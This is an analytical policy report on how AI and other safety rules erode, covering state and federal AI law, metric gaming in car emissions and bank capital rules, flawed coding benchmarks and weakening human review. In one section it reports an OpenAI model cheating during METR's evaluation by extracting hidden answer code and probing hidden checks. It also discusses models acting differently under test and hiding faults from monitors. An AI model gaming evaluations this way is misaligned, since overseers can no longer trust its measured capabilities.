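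Legislators disagreed over the details for two years, and in August 2025 they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it. The company argued, among other things, that Colorado was regulating work done entirely outside the state (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). The law applied to xAI even though the company had no offices in Colorado. The federal Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and on 27 April a judge suspended enforcement with the state's agreement. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

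Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, after votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The new law removes the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. They must explain the system's role within 30 days of an unfavourable result. People can also correct false data and ask for a human review, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before going to court.

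PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change to Colorado's AI law as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. The new law does have some force, because it covers employees and job applicants, whom the state's privacy law mostly leaves out, and voids contract terms that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto someone else. Its sponsors said it would protect consumers without being onerous for business.

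Colorado's narrowing of its AI law still counts as erosion under this report's test. The old law never took effect, so nobody had measured its costs or benefits, and its critics relied on the expected burden rather than evidence of lower risk. The new rights are also a poor substitute for checking a system in advance. A rejected applicant can challenge one decision but may have no way to see that the software rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones. Enforcement may also start late. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law As The FTC Signals A New Federal* (2026) reports that it is on hold until the attorney general writes detailed rules and the constitutional case ends.

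The data company Palantir moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area in February 2026. It had called Colorado's AI law "onerous and costly" in a public filing, according to Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company, Palantir, could mean economic pain*. But state leaders had promised 20 months before the move to revise the law, and moving the head office would not have exempted Palantir, because the law covered companies doing business in Colorado. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) notes that the company gave few details about the move. The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, estimated that the departure would lead to the loss of 724 jobs, and had earlier warned that the AI law could eliminate 30,000 technology jobs. Legislators may respond to such projections even if few firms leave.

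### Washington tries to override the states

A national law can stop states from competing to have the weakest rules if Congress sets a floor that states may exceed. If Congress instead sets a ceiling, the law can remove the stricter state laws on which a California effect depends. Most federal proposals since 2025 have been closer to a ceiling.

| Date | Federal step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
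| May 2025 | The House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump ordered lawsuits against state AI laws and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones | The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws | Congress had passed no such law by early December |
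| 4 June 2026 | Two House members drafted a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development, along with compulsory audits of the largest developers | The same members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed to treat some state laws as already overridden | It took public comments until 31 July |
| 23 July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | On 19 November one sponsor proposed to let stricter state laws stand |

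Supporters of overriding state AI laws give reasons besides lower costs. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes the White House's David Sacks warning of 50 different state regimes. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, points to states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that he told a panel in December 2026 that services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard, and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs. His group estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that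 this figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

The June draft showed that a national law could replace one protection with another. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed outside auditors would inspect the largest developers every six months, with full access to staff and systems, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. This would strengthen oversight of developers in states without such a law. But the audits, like the broadest limits on the states, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and meanwhile no state could respond to a new danger in how companies build AI.

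By the end of November 2026, the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month. The revised FRONTIER Act would set a minimum standard, but its Republican co-author had not accepted the changes.

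Meanwhile, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI-related laws in 2025, according to Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation*. Some were minor, but states do not seem to be competing mainly to have the fewest rules. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although Schruers's group had asked him to veto it. Minnesota banned tools that make realistic nude images of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI asked a federal court to block the ban and lost in September 2026, mainly because it had waited too long to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The company has appealed.

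### Do rival states have to deregulate?

Governments may weaken rules to keep up with one another even when no company is about to move. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) traces this to the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri disputes the three assumptions behind it: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows a country down considerably, and that the lead brings more security than the lost oversight would have.

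He argues that leads do not last, citing the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If so, a country that weakens its rules to get ahead gives up lasting protection for a few months' advantage. But the rapid spread of capabilities also weakens the case for one country regulating alone, because a capability its own developers hold back may soon arrive from abroad. Even a short lead could matter if Critch is right that an early advantage can decide who sets the terms.

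On the cost of regulation, Abiri reports that companies find good governance rules helpful and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the research he cites is about pollution, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This evidence supports his view of audits and incident reports better than it would support a pause of several years. OpenAI's new monitoring requires noticeably more computing, but probably not enough to decide a contest between countries.

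His third argument is that deregulation harms security. He expects a lack of oversight to bring more cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation at first, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. These harms would also reach the country that deregulated. How much one country's rules would reduce them depends on where the dangerous systems come from, and his evidence that systems spread quickly makes this harder to know.

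If all three assumptions are false, a country loses by deregulating even when its rival deregulates too, so it is not in the prisoner's dilemma that the title of Abiri's paper suggests. A country that deregulates anyway is making a mistake or doing its companies a favour, and Abiri says the idea survives because it suits technology companies and politicians. A government that is making a mistake can restore its rules alone and be better off, whereas one in a real dilemma first needs some assurance about its rivals. Abiri makes a good case that removing cheap safeguards is a mistake. For expensive ones the dilemma may be real, and governments act on the gain they expect, whether or not it exists. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration defended its order against state AI laws as necessary to compete with China.

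## What happens when safety is judged by a measurement?

A government that keeps a strict rule still has to find out whether firms obey it. It can rarely observe safety directly, so it measures something that usually goes with safety, such as the exhaust from a car on a test bench or a chatbot's answers to a list of questions. Metric gaming starts when firms find it cheaper to improve the measurement than to improve safety. The law and the inspections then continue, but the danger barely changes, and firms have not had to lobby a minister or move abroad.

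In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had noticed stable relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy, and had begun to set targets for the money supply. The relationships then broke down, most dramatically for the measures the banks had targeted. Goodhart meant the remark as a joke, but economists now call it Goodhart's law. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such a regularity can be genuine and still fail, because it depends on the institutions in place when people collected the data. For example, the number of fire drills a school holds may be a good sign of how careful its head teacher is, but it will stop being one if the ministry starts paying schools for each drill.

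The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to schoolchildren's test results taught the children the answers to particular test questions.

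Even an accurate measurement can do harm if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could measure output and reward it. They answered that most jobs combine several tasks that compete for a worker's attention. If a school pays teachers for exam results, they will spend more time on exam practice and less on teaching children to ask good questions, which exams don't measure. A stronger reward will shift more of their time. When the neglected task matters enough, the employer does better with a weak reward, or none, provided that workers will do a reasonable job without one. By the same reasoning, a large fine for failing one safety test gives a firm a reason to take staff away from dangers the test doesn't cover.

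### What honesty costs a carmaker

Suppose a law requires a carmaker to cut its cars' carbon dioxide emissions in an official test by 20 grams per kilometre. Each gram of real reduction costs €50 per car. The carmaker can also game the test, lowering the result without lowering emissions on the road, for example by taping over the gaps between body panels. The first gram of gaming costs little, but the cost rises with each further gram. After x grams of gaming, the next small reduction costs 5x euros per gram.

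A real cut costs €50 a gram. The cost of gaming rises steadily from €0 a gram to €50 a gram at 10 grams, so the carmaker games the first 10 grams. These cost €25 each on average, or €250 in total. The carmaker achieves the other 10 grams through real cuts, for €500.

| Per car | Honest firm | Gaming firm |
|---|---|---|
| Real cut | 20 g | 10 g |
| Cut in the test only | 0 g | 10 g |
| Measured cut | 20 g | 20 g |
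| Cost | €1,000 | €750 |

Both firms comply on paper, but the firm that games the test can charge €250 less for a similar car. An honest firm making €200 on each car would lose money if it matched that price. It has to game the test too, lose customers, or find some other advantage.

A regulator that suspected gaming could raise the target to 30 grams. The gaming firm would then make a real cut of 20 grams, as the law originally intended, at a total cost of €1,250. The honest firm would have to make a real cut of 30 grams, at a cost of €1,500. It would still be €250 behind, and it would be paying to meet a stricter target set because of its rival's gaming.

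Fines can remove the advantage if the gaming is illegal, but the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed €250 per car. If inspectors catch one gaming firm in ten, the fine must be more than €2,500 per car.

### The gap between the laboratory and the road

Before 2007 no European policy depended directly on a car's measured fuel consumption. The European Union announced a limit on average carbon emissions that year, passed it into law in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. Many member states also began taxing cars by the same measurements. A manufacturer that left its cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per vehicle.

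Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official figures with what cars used on the road. Their data came from a Dutch fuel-card company, which recorded the amount of fuel bought and the odometer reading at each visit. The sample contained 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers, most of whom drove company cars.

The oldest cars in the sample used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory. Cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. Official fuel consumption had fallen from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for cars released in 2006 to less than 4 litres, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres for 2008 cars to 5.9 litres for 2014 cars. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement recorded in laboratories since the policy began was false.

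The study had no unregulated cars for comparison, because the rules affected every manufacturer at about the same time. The case for gaming therefore rests on timing and on ruling out other explanations. The gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points after adjustment for factors such as car model, season and distance driven. It also grew at every manufacturer examined. Company-car drivers may accelerate harder than other people, but this would explain the increase only if they had come to accelerate much harder over the years.

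Manufacturers could do most of this gaming without fraud. They paid the test facilities, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to submit modified cars. Technicians overinflated tyres, taped down seams and removed side mirrors. Some manufacturers may also have tuned engines to the test's exact pattern of speeds.

Reynaert and Sallee calculate that the rules roughly tripled what a single firm could gain by gaming the test while its rivals stayed honest. An understated fuel-consumption figure had always helped to sell cars, but under the rules it also helped a manufacturer avoid the cost of compliance. In their simulations, buyers gained too, even when the false figures fooled them, because savings on compliance lowered car prices by more than buyers lost from the bad information. Customers therefore had little reason to demand an accurate test, and the harm fell on everyone affected by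 the extra emissions.

Volkswagen went further. In September 2015, American regulators accused it of installing software in diesel cars that recognised the official test and switched on the full pollution controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable emissions meters. About 11 million vehicles contained the software, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion, or about €2,700 per vehicle. In the carmaker example, a penalty of that size per vehicle would deter gaming if firms expected to be caught at least one time in ten.

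### German banks measure their own risk

Carmakers faced a test that someone else had written, but since 2007, banks that follow the international Basel II rules have been able to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually prefer to hold less of it because they find it an expensive way to fund loans. The old rules required roughly the same capital for every loan to a company, which made risky loans attractive. Under Basel II, a bank could hold less capital against a loan if it estimated that the borrower was less likely to default.

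Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the change in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach, and these made about half the loans. Supervisors had to approve each model, so the banks moved their loans to the new rules in stages. For several years, a company might have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of defaulting within a year, when only one bank's capital requirement for its loan depended on that estimate.

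Banks' estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. Their losses on these loans were similar to or higher than on other loans, so the lower estimates did not reflect safer lending. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Underestimation was worst at banks that were short of capital and so had most to gain from it. Replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

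An inspector looking for altered figures might have found none, because a bank's estimate for a borrower didn't suddenly fall when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The models performed worst on loans made after the reform, perhaps because banks no longer had the same reason to record bad news that a model might miss. Behn and colleagues think banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and that supervisors could not easily detect this in models with thousands of parameters. They say their findings do not concern outright fraud.

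The new approach also shifted lending toward the largest banks. Only they built approved systems, because building one was so expensive, and they then increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. A small bank that held the full amount of capital was at a disadvantage, and it could not remove that disadvantage by gaming the rules in the same way because it could not afford the model.

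The German study is stronger evidence of gaming than the Dutch one because it compares estimates for the same borrower under two rules at the same time. It is also the closer parallel to AI. Under a frontier safety policy, a developer designs many of its own tests and interprets the results, and it may be reluctant to declare that a model has reached a costly threshold.

### Counting computation instead of danger

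Lawmakers who don't trust capability tests can regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, which is simpler to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. California's main duties for frontier developers start at 10²⁶ operations. A training run on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

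Training computation has advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the bills for chips and electricity are hard to fake. A model also cannot lower the figure by giving worse answers in a test.

Computation thresholds weaken over time because a fixed amount of computation produces more capability every year. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a new model with that capability would fall below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or improve results after training by letting a model work longer on each question. These are ordinary ways to make AI cheaper, but a developer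 can also use them to stay below a threshold on purpose.

The European Commission can revise its threshold and designate a model that falls below it, but each revision gives developers another chance to lobby. A computation threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine first than for deciding which are safe.

### Two coding tests lose their value

Developers and regulators also need to know what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, became a standard test of this. In each problem, the model must repair a fault in a public software project, and hidden automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI used such results to track progress under its Preparedness Framework, so errors in them could affect safety decisions.

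OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole test. Some checks required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned. A competent programmer who had not seen the answers would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

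OpenAI also tested for contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers in training. It asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recall the problems, and every model reproduced some details or solutions. One OpenAI model had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The problems came from public software that AI developers commonly use for training, so contamination can happen without any intention to cheat.

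Unfair checks make a model look less capable than it is, while memorised answers make it look more capable. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so a regulator can't correct a model's score by adding or subtracting a few points.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but by July it had withdrawn the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so those models must have passed some of the broken problems. Some problems had checks so weak that they accepted incomplete repairs. A law that named this test in February would have been relying by July on a measurement that OpenAI no longer recommended.

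### A model that cheats in its examination

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden checks.

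| How METR scored attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put the model about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, the scoring choice alone would decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed one. There is a case for not counting cheating as success, since it is not the skill the task was meant to measure. But there is also a case for counting it, because a model that can break into the marking system has shown an ability that a safety regulator would want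 to know about.

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may be right, but it relies on the general trend in capabilities and on other test results that came from OpenAI rather than METR. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

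Carmakers chose to game the fuel test, whereas here the model itself cheated, perhaps against its developer's wishes. METR thinks the wording of the instructions may have affected how often it did so. The measurement is unreliable whether the developer or the model cheats. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to make its cars behave differently under test, but an AI model might learn to do this without anyone intending it. METR therefore warns that a later model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them.

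### What better measurement would cost

Keeping a test secret, or changing it often, makes it harder to game. Suppose the regulator in the carmaker example chooses at random between two tests, and tricks that work on both cost twice as much. The firm then games its result by 5 grams instead of 10, and its advantage over an honest rival falls from €250 to €125. OpenAI recommends testing AI models with questions that experts write privately. But outsiders can't check the quality of secret questions, and OpenAI found the faults in both coding tests by inspecting the problems. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspect problems in SWE-Bench Pro. Changing tests also makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. And secrecy doesn't help if the model can extract the answers during the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

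Checking a product in real use avoids the artificial conditions of a test. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added emissions tests on the road and later required new cars to record their own fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the newer laboratory test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them less often than the test assumed. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use and report incidents. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal use with revealing misbehaviour, and thinks only deep access to a company's systems can show whether models are learning to evade such monitoring. Such access puts trade secrets, and sometimes users' privacy, at risk. Monitoring in use may also come too late if the first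 failure is a catastrophe.

Regulators can add a cruder measurement that limits what a firm gains by gaming the main one. International bank rules now include a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total assets, whatever risk its models assign to them. If a bank lends €1 billion and its model cuts the risk-based requirement to €16 million, the leverage ratio still requires €30 million. But when the leverage ratio is the higher of the two requirements, a bank needs the same capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, which is the problem that risk models were meant to solve. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, nevertheless favour simpler measures such as this one. They add that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits the banks' discretion, although concern for domestic competitiveness makes it harder for countries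 to agree.

An AI law could likewise require a close examination of every model above a computation threshold, whatever its test scores. Examiners could then consider the scores alongside incident records and expert judgement instead of relying on a single number. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to attach weaker incentives to an incomplete measure. But examiners need discretion, and developers can try to influence how they use it, especially if developers choose and pay them. Using several measurements also helps less than it seems to if one fault, such as contamination from the same public data, affects them all.

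Liability makes a firm pay for the harm itself, so improving a test score alone gains it nothing. If carmakers had to pay €60 for every gram per kilometre that a car emitted on the road, spending €50 to cut a gram there would save them €10, while a gram cut only in the laboratory would save them nothing. A fuel tax works similarly, except that the driver pays. But somebody still has to measure the harm and show who caused it, which is easy for fuel and hard for a cyberattack in which criminals used two companies' models. A firm that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to conceal incidents, and no firm can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

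## Do limits on handing decisions to machines survive when machines are faster?

In Critch's example, a company board gives up a limit on delegation by letting its automated chief executive act without regular check-ins, even though it wishes rival boards would stop doing the same. The machine warns that it will then serve the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead.

The directors in the story drop the check because it has become the slowest part of the work. Nobody breaks a rule or deceives anyone. The story is imaginary, but the same pressure can arise wherever a person has to approve what a machine produces.

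### Why a faster machine makes the same check more expensive

Suppose a firm has one reviewer, who can examine 10 items a day, and a new machine produces 100. The firm can hire nine more reviewers, or it can let the queue grow by 90 items a day. It can also cut the time spent on each item from 48 minutes to about five, assuming an eight-hour day. Or it can have the reviewer examine 10 items at random and let the other 90 through, which leaves most of the errors in place.

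Faster machines also increase what a rival gains by skipping the check. If a job needs nine hours of work and one hour of checking, a firm that skips the check finishes 10% sooner. If a machine does the work in 54 minutes and the check still takes an hour, the job takes 1.9 hours with the check and 0.9 hours without it, so a firm that skips the check finishes in about half the time.

A check that takes one hour still takes one hour after machines get faster. Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether safeguards put competitors at enough of a disadvantage that they drop them, and for limits on delegation the answer can change over time. Firms that accept a limit today may be unable to compete under it once the machines improve, unless checking speeds up as well.

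### A company that doubled its output

Programmers usually read one another's changes before adding them to a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this practice at a software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 "pull requests" (packages of proposed changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI, measured by the number of accepted pull requests.

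The company reached its target in the tenth month, when it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. Pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

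Combining the growth in volume with these shares gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests at the start:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no review rose about ninefold. The company's target counted accepted changes, so it reflected the extra output but not the loss of review.

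The study does not show that the software got worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and fixes did not become more common soon after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss security holes, faults nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewers who approve a change without comment may also have read it carefully. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance. The pressure came from a manager's target, and the study does not examine the company's rivals.

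Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. But the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before such agents were in use, so AI does not explain all of the difference.

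In open-source projects, which outsiders can contribute to, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that work from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human work but was accepted faster.

### Does the person catch the error?

Even a firm that keeps a person overseeing its machines may get little protection from doing so. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials may overrule the machine, and the strictest require "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably provide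 any of these kinds of oversight.

Green also argues that such policies can make things worse. Suppose a welfare agency wants to buy software that predicts fraud, and the public distrusts it. A rule that lets the agency use the software as long as a caseworker makes the final decision removes the main objection, so nobody has to establish whether the software works. The caseworker has 60 files to close that day and follows the software's score without correcting its errors. When an innocent family loses its benefits, the agency and the vendor can both blame the caseworker. This is an argument about incentives, since a survey of policies cannot show how many agencies would have rejected their software without such a rule.

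Newer experiments mostly support his doubts about reviewers. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but still only 45% when it was wrong. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found in experiments in the Netherlands that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's, so hurried officials may trust any confident adviser too much, whether human or machine.

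### Decisions "based solely" on a machine

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", such as an automatic refusal of credit. Firms could try to avoid this restriction by having a person approve the machine's decisions without really reviewing them. Regulators responded that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

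The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's restriction after leaving the EU but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, separately from its changes to the AI Act.

| | When may a machine decide alone? | What can the person affected do? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | When a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | Ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
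| UK Act of 2025 | In most cases, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health or religion | The same, with a right to information about the decision |
| Commission's proposal | On the same three grounds, but automation can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could decide | The same as under the GDPR |

The British change turned a general restriction with exceptions into a general permission with safeguards. Under the old rule, a firm needed one of the three grounds before it let software refuse someone a loan. Under the new rule, the applicant has to notice the problem and ask for a person to review the decision. This costs the lender much less, because if 2% of 10,000 rejected applicants object, its staff have to examine only 200 files.

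The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a firm cannot escape the rule by having a clerk approve everything. This may improve on the old law, which some firms satisfied in name only. But the British government presented the Act as a way to promote growth, and the Commission presented its proposal as part of a drive for simpler rules and competitiveness. Neither reason is evidence that automated decisions have become less harmful, and a right to object afterwards protects only people who use it. The British reform therefore counts as erosion for ordinary data, though the amount of protection lost depends on how often the old restriction led to real human decisions.

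### "Appropriate" human judgement over weapons

Pentagon directive 3000.09 has governed American policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. According to a Department of Defense summary, the people who command and operate these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This wording is flexible and does not require a person to approve every shot. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, the official responsible told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

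On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The order did not itself remove the sentence about human judgement.

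The military had already changed a less public text, its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, covers the version approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected move from current systems "in which a human initiates actions" to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The human would then no longer control the pace by starting each action, and would have to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

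The doctrine says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. This is unusually clear evidence that competition is the reason for considering such systems, because the military itself cites its rivals. It is weaker evidence about what happens in battle, since the passage appears in a chapter on the future and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

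Other parts of the government have tried to preserve human control. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Since September, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). That rule applies while a system is being prepared, when a few hours' delay rarely gives an enemy an advantage. But also in September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command because, he said, "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

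### Anthropic's contract limits

A supplier can also limit what is delegated to machines by refusing certain uses of its product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts a federal appeals court's description of one such dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and two days later the company refused.

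Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed all lawful uses but said the system would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI maintained that the contract fixed those rules as they stood when it signed. If a court disagreed, the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own policy, whereas Anthropic's ban did not depend on Pentagon policy.

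The government took its business elsewhere, and on 3 March Hegseth also formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The designation also restricted contractors' use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and attributed it to the failed negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

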